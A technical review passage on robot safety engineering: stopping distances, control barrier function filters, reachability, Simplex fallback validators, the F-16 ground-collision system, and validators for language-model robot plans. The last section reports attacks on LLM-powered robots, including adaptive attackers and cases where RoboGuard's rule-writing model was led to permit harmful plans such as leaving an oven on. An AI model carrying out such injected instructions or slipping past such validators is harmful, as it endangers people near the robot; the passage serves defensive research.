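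Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, describe a tracked rescue robot with a wireless stop whose parts cost less than €90. The transmitter uses three radio protocols, and the robot cuts motor power if none of them delivers a message for 300 ms. They switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings. The last column shows how far the example robot would travel during the longest delay.

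| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms | 0.05 m |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms | 0.18 m |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms | 0.10 m |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms | 0.20 m |
| Long-range radio only, 12 m | 249 ms | 268 ms | 0.43 m |

These times are for switching the power back on, because leftover voltage would have distorted measurements of switching it off. The radio delay should be about the same in both directions, but the figures don't include the time the motors take to stop or the person's response time. If the link fails just before someone presses the button, the robot may carry on for up to 300 ms, and the example robot would travel 0.48 m in that time before starting to brake.

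A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause more false stops. Suppose a single radio link sends 20 messages a second and loses one in ten at random. A 300 ms silence requires about six losses in a row, which happens roughly once every 15 hours. With a 150 ms limit, three losses are enough, so the robot stops about once a minute, and the distance is only 0.24 m shorter. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for example when a robot drives behind a metal shelf, so the limit should be based on measurements in the building where the robot will work.

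*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses a limit of 192 ms. That was possible partly because the robot stayed in a small work cell with a single wireless access point. A warehouse robot moves between access points, which adds delay, so it would probably need a longer limit. In 12 trials, the researchers broke the connection in four ways, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s.

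The slowest trial took longer than the study's worst case of 1.1 s, which appears to be based on a normal radio delay of 39 ms. If the radio is silent for the full 192 ms, the worst-case delays add up to about 1.27 s, and an approaching person walks about a quarter of a metre farther. The researchers have not yet measured how often the system causes false stops, so it is too early to say whether 192 ms is a practical limit.

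### Stopping abruptly or slowing down early

A robot can keep full speed until someone comes too close and then brake hard, or it can slow down beforehand. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that a slower robot needs less room to stop, so people who are only passing by are less likely to halt it.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common way to slow a robot early. The robot has an outer warning field and an inner protective field. As a person moves from the outer boundary to the inner one, the robot's speed falls linearly from full speed to zero. With boundaries at 4 m and 1 m, the example robot would move at 0.8 m/s when a person is 2.5 m away. At that speed it needs only 1.58 m of separation.

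Slowing down also delays the robot. The example robot takes 3.1 s longer to drive 5 m at half speed than at full speed. If it stops completely and then accelerates at the same rate as it brakes, it loses 0.8 s plus the time it spends standing still, which is at least two seconds on MiR's robots. Slowing down for everyone nearby can therefore delay the robot more than an occasional short stop.

*An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024) tested how much time a robot can save by calculating its stopping distance more precisely. In the experiment, at the University of Udine, 27 people walked back and forth near a robot arm during a task that takes 30 s without interruptions. All three methods tested stop the robot without slowing it down early. One used a fixed zone based on the worst-case stopping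 time. The other two adjusted the zone to the arm's current movement, either by calculating the shortest possible stop or by choosing from a list of stopping times.

| Method | Stopping time | Zone radius | Task time | Stops per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zone | 0.40 s | 1.75 m | 90.4 s | 20.1 |
| Stopping time from a list | 0.20 s | about 0.6 m | 42.5 s | 16.3 |
| Shortest stop calculated | 0.17 s | about 0.5 m | 35.5 s | 7.3 |

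All three methods assumed that people approach at 1.6 m/s, so the adjusted zones did not rely on people moving slowly. The participants were told to keep walking at a constant speed and ignore the robot, so the results provide little evidence of how people would react to an arm that keeps moving half a metre away.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compares a stop zone recalculated every 0.1 s with a conventional method that slows the robot according to distance. Production took 11% longer with the recalculated stop zone than with no safety stops, and longer still with the conventional method.

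Bricher and Müller found that a robot finished a task up to 35% faster when it slowed down only near a person than when it ran slowly all the time. They tested one person on one task. Their robot may still touch someone at low speed, which may be acceptable for a light arm but is much less so for a loaded warehouse robot.

Comfort is another reason to slow down. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality*, a small study by Wu and Moeslund (2018), people preferred a large robot to slow down gradually as it approached them.

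These results suggest that in an open aisle, calculating the stop zone accurately is better than slowing down for everyone nearby. The robot still has to slow down before it reaches the end of a shelf, where a person may first become visible at 2 m.

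## Limiting the commands that reach the motors

A planner may drive a robot toward the end of a shelf too fast even when the planner's designers have calculated the right speed. An override constraint can enforce that speed. The simplest kind is a fixed number that software compares with every command.

### Fixed limits

Zhong and colleagues give each type of robot its own limits on joint position, speed, acceleration, motor torque, braking, slope and step height. Their robots share learned models but not these limits, because one robot's braking distance does not predict another's. A learned model ranks the possible actions, but it cannot restore an action that was ruled out for breaking a limit.

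A speed limit is easy to enforce. If the planner commands 2.0 m/s and the limit is 1.6 m/s, the software sends 1.6 m/s. A position limit is harder because a joint can't stop instantly, so its maximum allowed speed must fall as it nears the limit. For example, an arm joint that brakes at 200°/s² and is 10° from its limit must turn no faster than √(2 × 200 × 10), or about 63°/s, to stop in time. The same applies to a workspace limit, such as a line on the floor that the robot must not cross.

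A force limit can lengthen a robot's braking distance. The example robot weighs 200 kg, so braking at 2 m/s² takes 400 N. Suppose a designer caps the wheel force at 200 N so that the robot can't push hard against a person. If the cap also applies to braking, the braking distance from 1.6 m/s doubles from 0.64 m to 1.28 m. The cap should apply only to forces that drive the robot forward.

Fixed limits need almost no computing and are easy to check, but they have to be strict enough for the most dangerous place in the building. The example robot must slow to just under 1.1 m/s as it approaches a shelf end, in case someone walks out. If that were its limit everywhere, it would take 91 s to travel 100 m of aisle instead of 63 s.

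### A limit that changes with distance and speed

A control barrier function expresses the robot's safety margin as a single number, h, that depends on the robot's state. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines the safe set as all states in which h is zero or more. The filter must choose commands that keep h from falling below zero.

For the example robot, driving straight towards an obstacle that stands still, a suitable function is:

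h = d − v²/(2a) − 0.3

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the braking rate of 2 m/s². The result, h, is the distance the robot would have left over if it braked fully now and kept its 0.3 m clearance. At 1.6 m/s and 3 m from the obstacle, h is 3 − 0.64 − 0.3 = 2.06 m.

The filter could simply forbid h to fall, as some earlier versions of the method did. But h falls whenever this robot drives towards an obstacle without braking fully, so the robot would have to brake fully even for an obstacle 50 m away. The version that Ames and colleagues describe lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form, with time in seconds, the condition is:

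dh/dt ≥ −h

The margin h may shrink at up to 2.06 m/s when it is 2.06 m, but at only 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m. In theory, a margin that starts above zero can therefore never reach zero.

To turn this into a limit on the robot's acceleration u, note that the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u. This gives dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives:

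u ≤ a(h/v − 1)

The table applies this limit at 1.6 m/s, with a planner that asks for an acceleration of +0.5 m/s².

| Distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.06 m | +0.58 m/s² | +0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1.06 m | −0.68 m/s² | −0.68 m/s² |
| 0.94 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The filter sends the permitted command closest to the planner's. At 3 m, that is the planner's own command. At 2 m, the planner still commands acceleration, but the filter makes the robot brake gently. At 0.94 m, the filter permits only full braking. If the planner instead commanded a steady 1.6 m/s, the filter would not intervene until 2.54 m.

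Designers can adjust how early the filter acts. With the condition dh/dt ≥ −2h, the robot could hold its speed until 1.74 m but would then have to brake harder. The safe set is the same in both cases.

If the robot can also steer, the filter has more than one command to adjust. It solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, that minimises the squared difference between the planner's commands and the ones it sends. The designer has to decide what change in steering counts the same as a 1 m/s² change in braking. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) points out that the closest command is not always the best one for the task.

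The calculation so far assumes that the brakes respond at once, but the example robot's brakes take 0.2 s. If the robot were 0.94 m from an obstacle at full speed, it would travel 0.32 m before it started to brake, then hit the obstacle at about 0.3 m/s. Calculating h for the position the robot will have reached 0.2 s later corrects this. At 3 m, the limit then drops to about +0.18 m/s², so the filter no longer passes the planner's command of +0.5 m/s². At 2 m, the filter requires −1.08 m/s² instead of −0.68 m/s². Full braking begins at 1.26 m, which matches the stopping distance plus clearance calculated earlier.

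### Finding a valid barrier function

Some measures of distance don't work as barrier functions. For example, h = d − 0.3 changes at a rate that depends only on the robot's speed. The commanded acceleration doesn't appear in the condition, so the filter can't satisfy the condition by adjusting it.

Ames and colleagues describe a way to build h from an evasive manoeuvre. They set h to the smallest margin that would occur during the manoeuvre if the robot began it now. With full braking as the manoeuvre and d − 0.3 as the margin, this gives the h used above. The construction also ensures that a permitted command exists, because full braking satisfies the condition as long as h is zero or more and the obstacle stands still.

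There may be no such formula for more complicated machines. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. During flight, the filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The closer the aircraft comes to a state from which the manoeuvre would fail, the more the filter mixes the manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. On the example robot, mixing 47% full braking with 53% of the planner's +0.5 m/s² command would give the same −0.68 m/s².

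The tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights. Limits on g-forces, altitude and position held every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is good evidence that such filters can work on fast, complicated machines. But the limits depended on the aircraft's own motion and position, whereas a warehouse robot's filter also has to detect people and obstacles.

### Reachability, predictive filters and shields

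*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that barrier functions and several other methods share a principle. A filter allows a command only if a known fallback strategy would still keep the robot safe afterwards. The methods differ in how they establish that the fallback would work.

Reachability analysis finds every state from which the robot can still avoid failure. It models the problem as a game in which the controller tries to keep the robot far from failure while an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within set bounds, such as a slippery floor or a person's sudden step. A computer solves the game backwards in time over a grid of states, which gives the largest possible safe set and the best evasive command for each state.

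The size of the grid is the main obstacle. With 100 values each for distance and speed, the example robot needs 10,000 grid points. Six variables would need a trillion, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. The basic form of this filter also intervenes late. It would not change the example robot's commands until only full braking could keep it safe, and the robot might then jerk as the filter repeatedly took and returned control. If the solution is smooth enough, designers can use it as a barrier function to get gentler corrections.

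A predictive safety filter runs while the robot is moving. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter searches at every step for a short plan that stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Among these plans, it chooses the one whose first command is closest to the planner's. The robot carries out that command, and the search starts again. If the filter finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of the last valid one.

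Wabersich and Zeilinger's model of the robot is uncertain, so they tighten the limits for later steps of the plan. The guarantee then holds with a probability the designer chooses. The plan must also be long enough to reach the safe state. A half-second plan could not bring the example robot to a standstill from more than 1.0 m/s, so the filter would need a longer plan to permit full speed.

A shield for discrete actions suits a robot that chooses from a short list, such as forward, left and right. The designer describes the situation as a finite set of states, and software works out which actions could make failure unavoidable. While the robot is working, the shield blocks those actions and substitutes a safe one.

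Corsi and colleagues reduce how often the shield has to run. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, but a small neural network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the final action. For indoor navigation, the small network also receives 11 laser distances. Verification software finds the input combinations for which the small network is safe whatever the large model computes, and the shield checks actions only for the rest. The verification is statistical, so small unsafe regions may remain among the inputs labeled safe.

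| Method | What it needs to know | What it guarantees | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | How the robot moves; a valid h | h stays at zero or more if the model and measurements are right | Small at each step, but finding h can be hard |
| Reachability | How the robot moves; bounds on disturbances | Safety against the worst disturbance within the bounds | Very large beforehand, small at each step |
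| Predictive filter | How the robot moves; a safe end state | A plan to the safe state always remains, sometimes only with a chosen probability | A new plan at each step |
| Discrete shield | A finite list of states and actions, and their effects | The robot takes no action that the model marks as unsafe | Grows with the number of states; a stored table is quick to read |

For the example robot in a straight aisle, a barrier function is probably the best choice, because the formula is short and easy to check. A predictive filter makes more sense for an arm with many joints, if the computer can find plans fast enough.

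### How well filters work on real robots

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, tested a filter on a wheeled robot that detects obstacles with an ordinary colour camera. They first built a barrier filter in simulation, where it could use the positions of obstacles. They then trained a neural network to imitate its corrections from three camera images, the robot's speed and the planner's command. The network takes 9.2 ms to compute each correction.

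The robot made 180 runs with three planners in three places, past fixed obstacles and a moving person. Collisions with people fell from 29 in the 90 runs without the filter to 10 in the 90 with it, and other collisions fell from 22 to 9. The robot also reached its goal more often with the filter, because a collision ended the run. But it ran out of time nine times instead of twice, because the filter slowed it down in crowded places.

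*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes tests of a learned approximation of reachability on a walking robot. The researchers placed a bin in the robot's path in ten arrangements, so without the filter it always collided. With the filter on and using a laser scanner and a camera, the robot hit the bin once, and the filter changed 32% of its commands. With the camera alone, it hit the bin five times, and the filter changed 43%. The robot averaged only about a quarter of a metre per second, so the results provide little evidence about faster robots.

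The table compares the two experiments and adds the walking robot's results with the laser scanner alone.

| Experiment | Collisions, without and with filter | Goal reached, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues, camera | 57% → 21% | 41% → 69% |
| Walking robot, laser scanner and camera | 100% → 10% | 0% → 80% |
| Walking robot, camera only | 100% → 50% | 0% → 40% |
| Walking robot, laser scanner only | 100% → 10% | 0% → 70% |

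Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations with their shield in three simulated tasks, and only small losses of performance.

The loss in task success can be larger. In *SAGE* (2026) simulations of robots carrying a load together, a barrier filter cut the time steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but task success fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. Changing how the planner was trained, with the filter still in place, raised success to 71.0% and reduced collisions further. The loss therefore came partly from a planner that wasn't prepared for the filter's corrections.

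A filter can reduce collisions without greatly lowering task success. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter for vision-language-action models reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 66% to 27%. Task success was 63% without the filter and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A robot that still collides in a fifth of its runs is unsafe around people. The filters with the highest remaining collision rates in the table are neural networks that rely on a camera. A network trained to imitate a barrier filter lacks the filter's mathematical guarantee, so these robots still need a separate protective stop.

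### When no command is permitted

The example function assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person 2 m away walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the same condition requires braking at 2.68 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The designer can correct the function by also subtracting the 1.28 m that the person walks while the robot brakes. This makes h −0.22 m, even before allowing for the 0.2 s delay. The robot was going too fast when the person appeared, so the filter can only brake as hard as possible.

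The software may also fail to find a permitted command in time, even when one exists. *Physical AI* therefore calls for a fallback for when calculations fail, as well as up-to-date measurements and corrections that the robot can carry out. On the example robot, the fallback could be full braking, or the filter could hand control to a simpler controller.

Two limits can also conflict. Suppose the robot carries a tall load that tips over if the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s². At 0.94 m from an obstacle, the barrier condition requires braking at 2 m/s², which exceeds the load limit. The designer can avoid the conflict by using a braking rate of 1 m/s² in h. The robot then starts its hardest permitted braking at 1.58 m from the obstacle, plus 0.32 m for the delay, and satisfies both limits.

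That works only if the robot sees the obstacle early enough. For emergencies, the designer has to rank the limits in advance. For example, dropping a box is better than hitting a person. Ames and colleagues rank safety and the task in a similar way. Their optimisation can relax the requirement to make progress towards the goal, at a penalty, but not the safety condition.

A safety limit can also block the robot's task. *VLPSA* (2026) describes failures in which a robot arm tried to pick up an object that its filter treated as an obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) addresses this with a filter that uses the planner's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence the planner, to identify the target and take it off the list of obstacles. This makes the filter depend on the planner it is supposed to check. If the planner mistakes a person's hand for the target, the filter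 stops protecting the hand. It would be safer to exempt only objects that an independent detector has recognised as harmless.

### When the model of the robot is wrong

With 100 kg on board, the example robot brakes at 1.33 m/s² and needs 0.96 m to stop from full speed. A filter that assumes 2 m/s² could delay full braking until the obstacle is 0.94 m away, so the robot would hit it even if the brakes responded instantly.

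Ames and colleagues note that the barrier condition can correct small errors. If h slips below zero, the condition requires it to rise, which brings the robot back to the safe set. This works only if the robot has braking power to spare. The example function is based on the full 2 m/s², so once h has slipped to −0.1 m, full braking only keeps it there, and the robot stops 0.2 m from the obstacle instead of 0.3 m. If the function were based on 1.5 m/s² while the brakes could deliver 2 m/s², full braking from 1.6 m/s would initially raise h at about 0.5 m/s.

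Predictive filters can also fail if the robot's behavior deviates even slightly from the model, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*. They add a second calculation with softened limits, which always has a solution and leads the robot back to a state where the original filter works. The robot may break a limit while it recovers, so designers need to leave a margin between the software limit and the actual hazard.

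In a hardware test reported in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot completed all ten obstacle courses with a learned barrier filter, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The barrier value occasionally dipped below zero, perhaps because of an inaccurate model or noisy measurements. The robot still didn't collide, because the calculation used enlarged obstacles to provide a safety margin.

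### When the robot doesn't see the obstacle

A correct formula gives a wrong answer if the distance it uses is wrong. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters given the true positions of objects preserved safety and task success more reliably than filters that worked from images and language. The image-based filters still had high collision rates on the grasping and wiping tasks.

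When a person leaves the camera's view, the filter from Yoo and colleagues has to rely on an old estimate of the person's speed, so they added a margin for changes in pace or direction. In simulation, the robot collided with people in 10.8% of runs with this margin and 15.3% without it. But the margin also made the robot run out of time more often, in 12.1% of runs instead of 9.2%.

For areas the robot has not seen, Hsu and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which requires the robot to always be able to stop within the space it has already seen to be free. The edge of the visible area therefore counts as an obstacle. If the example robot can see only 1 m ahead at a corner, this rule limits it to 1.3 m/s after allowing for the delay and the clearance. The rule protects against a hidden pallet but not against someone walking out from behind the shelf. To guard against that, the designer has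 to assume that a person may already be approaching from just beyond the visible edge.

### When the robot halts and never proceeds

Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle and the planner keeps sending commands to drive straight ahead. The filter stops the robot 0.3 m from the pallet. The planner and filter both work as designed, but the robot stays there until something changes.

Yoo and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one that tests a sample of commands and stops the robot if none is acceptable. In a simulated lobby, one planner reached its goal in 65 of 100 runs without a filter, 22 with the earlier filter and 78 with the new one. With the earlier filter, it ran out of time in 54 runs.

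A robot can also freeze because its filter assumes that everyone nearby will behave in the worst possible way. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not find a safe enough gap to merge into moderate traffic. A filter that adapts its assumptions to how people are behaving lets the robot move more freely, but its safety guarantee fails if someone does something unexpected.

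In the blocked aisle, the robot needs a planner that identifies which limit is holding it back and searches for another route, rather than a weaker filter. A timer can trigger replanning if the filter has held the robot for a few seconds. If the new route also fails, the robot can ask a person to move the pallet.

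## Checking decisions and handing control to a simpler controller

The filters described so far correct the planner's commands but leave it in control. A fallback validator can instead reject the planner's decision and hand control of the robot to a simpler fallback controller. Most designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994.

### The Simplex architecture

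Sha's group wanted a safe way to try out new, complicated controllers on machines that must not fail. In their design, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, a fallback controller stands by, and a monitor operates a switch that connects one of them to the motors. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers later used the same design to replace control software on running machines. On a modern robot, the planner is the advanced controller and the monitor is the fallback validator.

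The fallback controller does not need the planner's abilities, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as fundamental to Simplex. The example robot's planner has to find routes and pass people in narrow aisles, while its fallback controller only has to brake in a straight line, so engineers can test the fallback controller thoroughly.

A second copy of the planner would be a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies share design faults, which are common in learned components. If one copy mistakes a glass door for an open aisle, the other probably will too.

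### The switching rule

The validator only has to test whether the fallback controller could still reach a safe state if the robot acted on the planner's choice until the next check, which is possible without testing whether that choice is good.

Suppose the validator checks the robot every T seconds and the planner wants to continue at speed v. If the validator accepts, the robot covers v × T before the next check. If it then rejects the next decision, the robot still needs its stopping distance, v × t + v²/2a, and a clearance c. The validator may therefore accept only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies:

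d ≥ c + v × (T + t) + v²/2a

The example robot has a delay of 0.2 s and a check every 0.1 s, so the limit at full speed is 0.3 + 0.48 + 0.64 = 1.42 m. If the obstacle is 1.43 m away, the validator accepts and the robot drives another 0.16 m. At 1.27 m the validator rejects, and the robot stops 0.31 m from the obstacle.

A validator that ignored the time until the next check would use 1.26 m as its limit. It would accept at 1.27 m, and the robot would end up 0.15 m from the obstacle, half the intended clearance. Less frequent checks require a larger limit because the robot travels farther between them. With a check every 0.5 s, the limit grows to 2.06 m, which is farther than the 2 m at which a person may first appear at the end of a shelf.

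When a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the validator has to add the 1.76 m they cover in 1.1 s, so the limit becomes 3.18 m.

The rule can allow only states from which the fallback controller provably recovers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, call this set of states the controller's region of attraction. If engineers prove the example robot's braking only for a 100 kg load, the validator has to use 1.74 m even when the robot is empty. Jäger and colleagues instead construct the region for the current conditions while the robot is running, and they let the robot switch between several fallback controllers. In their tests, the system remained safe when they injected faults.

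### Returning control to the planner

Suppose the example robot follows about 1.42 m behind a cart moving at the same speed, and the validator treats the cart as a fixed obstacle. When the gap shrinks to 1.41 m, the validator rejects the planner's decision and the robot brakes. The gap grows, the validator accepts the planner's decisions again, the robot speeds up, and the gap shrinks. As this cycle repeats, the robot jerks along behind the cart. Rapid switching can also make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

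The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control to the planner than for taking it away. The example robot could switch to the fallback controller at 1.42 m and return to the planner only when the aisle is clear for 2.5 m. A minimum wait also helps, such as the two seconds MiR's robots wait after a protective stop. The planner also has to start from fresh sensor readings, as after a reset.

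As with a protective stop, the cause determines whether the robot may continue on its own. If the planner commanded full speed towards a wall that the scanner could plainly detect, a person should investigate before the planner controls the robot again. A person should also investigate if the validator has intervened, say, three times in a minute.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems. The first balances a rod upright on the end of a motor-driven arm, using a small neural network as the main controller and a conventional controller as the fallback. The monitor calculates an instability index every 2 ms from the angles and speeds of the arm and the rod. The index is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of a deliberately cautious estimate of the region from which the fallback can recover.

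The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod, the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the rod. The monitor then returned control to the network. To check the region, the researchers sampled its boundary in simulation and varied the model's parameters by 5%. They found no point from which recovery failed, though they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

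The monitor checks the current state but does not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues say a sound design needs that prediction, for the same reason that the example robot's rule needs the extra 0.16 m. They left it out because the region was conservative and computing time was short. The slowest of 10,000 round trips to the neural network took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available.

The second system is a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A neural network steered it through a 20 m corridor with two turns. The monitor used three zones based on laser scanner distances. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, so these caps were override constraints. In the innermost zone, the fallback controller stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

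| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Network commands nearly top speed towards a wall or obstacle | Rover slows in stages and does not collide |
| Someone throws a cardboard box in front of the rover | Monitor triggers a stop within 100 ms |
| Simulated attacker doubles the network's speed to 2 m/s | Rover finishes the course; the caps slow it in places, but it never has to stop |

Nesti and colleagues recorded no false stops and no missed obstacles. The tests show that the switch works, but they took place in one laboratory's corridors, and the planner and monitor relied on the same laser scanner. If the scanner had failed to register the box, both would have missed it. The researchers recommend a separate check for sensor faults. The planner and monitor also shared a chip, but were kept separate by a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into isolated parts. Three of the researchers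 have a financial stake in the company that makes the hypervisor, and two of them sit on its board.

### Aircraft standards and a system that has saved pilots

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standards organisation ASTM International describes it in standard F3269. The titles listed in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) show that the standard's scope grew from unmanned aircraft containing complex functions in the 2017 version to aircraft in general in the 2021 version. The 2021 title also mentions run-time assurance by name.

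The standard gives aircraft makers a recognised way to use software that they can't certify by the usual methods, by concentrating the evidence on the monitor, the switch and the fallback instead. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) discusses some difficulties with this approach. If the monitor relies on something that the complex function calculates, such as the aircraft's position, engineers have to move that calculation out of the function or certify the function to the monitor's level. They may also need a separate function to check sensor data before the monitor uses it. If the monitor has to weigh uncertain evidence, it may itself become a complex learned system that is at least as hard to certify as the function it monitors.

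For the example robot, this means that neither the distance nor the speed in the switching rule should come from the planner.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, carried by US F-16s since 2014, has one of the longest service records of any such system. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

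The trigger uses the same switching rule with a different manoeuvre. An F-16 diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second. If it needs one second to roll level and begin the pull-up, it loses 100 m in that time and roughly another 130 m during the pull-up. The system therefore has to act at a height of about 230 m, plus a safety margin.

The fighter jet's collision-avoidance system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. It should not act much earlier, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting low passes would have tempted them to switch it off. The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid collisions.

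By 2021, the US Air Force and the manufacturer had credited the system with saving about ten F-16s and their pilots. In one case, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for an F-16 system that detects an imminent crash and takes over even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

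This is strong evidence for the switching rule and for waiting until the last safe moment to switch. It is weaker evidence for robots that work among people, because mountains are fixed obstacles that can be mapped in advance.

### Validators for plans written by language models

When a language model writes a plan, the validator can check it before the robot moves. Rejecting a plan is then simple, because a robot that is standing safely can stay where it is. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks. The language model GPT-4 writes the plans, and a conventional program approves only those that follow the rules of the task and reach the goal, so the robot carries out only valid plans however often GPT-4 is wrong.

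Stacking blocks has a short, complete list of rules. "Don't endanger anyone" is harder to turn into one. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe, tries to do so in four steps:

1. Engineers write general safety rules, such as not harming people or blocking exits.
2. A separate language model applies these rules to the objects and places in the robot's current map. It doesn't receive the user's instruction, so an attacker can't talk it out of a rule.
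3. The model writes the results as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never enter area 3" or "always close the door afterwards".
4. Conventional software checks the plan against the formulas. If the plan breaks one, the software looks for a safe plan that stays as close as possible to the user's wishes.

In the researchers' tests with malicious instructions, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. When attackers adapted their instructions to RoboGuard, the robot carried out up to 5.2% of unsafe plans. The mathematical guarantee for the last step holds only if the formulas are right, which depends on an accurate map of the surroundings.

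A later test shows why that condition matters. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, ran RoboGuard on their own instructions and traced every harmful plan it accepted to an incorrect or incomplete formula. When one instruction asked the robot to leave an oven on with its door open, RoboGuard's language model wrote a formula that prohibited turning the oven off. Another formula prohibited switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it, and required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, as the attacker wanted. The checking software enforced these formulas correctly.

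Taheri and colleagues propose RuleGraph, a system that divides the judgement into several stages. It turns six general principles into rules for the current scene, splits the instruction into parts, and discards the harmful parts. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans in pairs, checking after every merge, until one plan satisfies all the rules. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids harm, but the model that judges the plan never receives this explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't lead it to approve a bad plan.

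The evaluation compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard, with a single language model that judges the whole plan, and with SafePlan, an earlier system that screens the instruction and then checks the plan. One set of 70 instructions contained only attacks. In most of the other 97 instructions, an attack was hidden among legitimate tasks, and the robot had to do those tasks without carrying out the attack.

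| System | Harmful plans, 70 attacks | Same, attacker can observe the checks | Harmful plans, 97 mostly mixed instructions | Handled correctly, same 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 98.6% | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Single judge | 4.3% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

In a further test, RuleGraph completed all 40 harmless instructions, so its safety didn't come from refusing everything. When the researchers replaced the separate plans with one plan that had to satisfy all the rules, 2.1% of the mixed instructions led to harmful plans and the share handled correctly fell to 67.0%.

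Zero failures in 97 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers designed the mixed instructions to expose a weakness of systems that accept or reject an instruction as a whole, which partly explains the large gap in the last column. RuleGraph also needs many language model calls for each plan, so it is suitable for checks before the robot sets off but not for checks every 0.1 s.

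### Checks of meaning and checks of motion

RoboGuard and RuleGraph overlap very little with the switching rule. They check whether a plan would cause harm if the robot carried it out as written, while the switching rule checks whether the robot's path will end in a collision.

| Situation in the warehouse | Check of meaning | Check of motion |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave the pallet in front of the fire exit" | Rejects, if a rule covers exits | Accepts, because the route is clear |
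| "Fetch the pallet", and a person steps into the aisle | Accepts, because the task is harmless | Rejects if the person is too close |
| "Fetch the pallet", and the map is out of date | Accepts | Accepts, if it relies on the map |
| "Take the ladder away", while someone is up on the shelving | Accepts, unless it has information about the person | Accepts |

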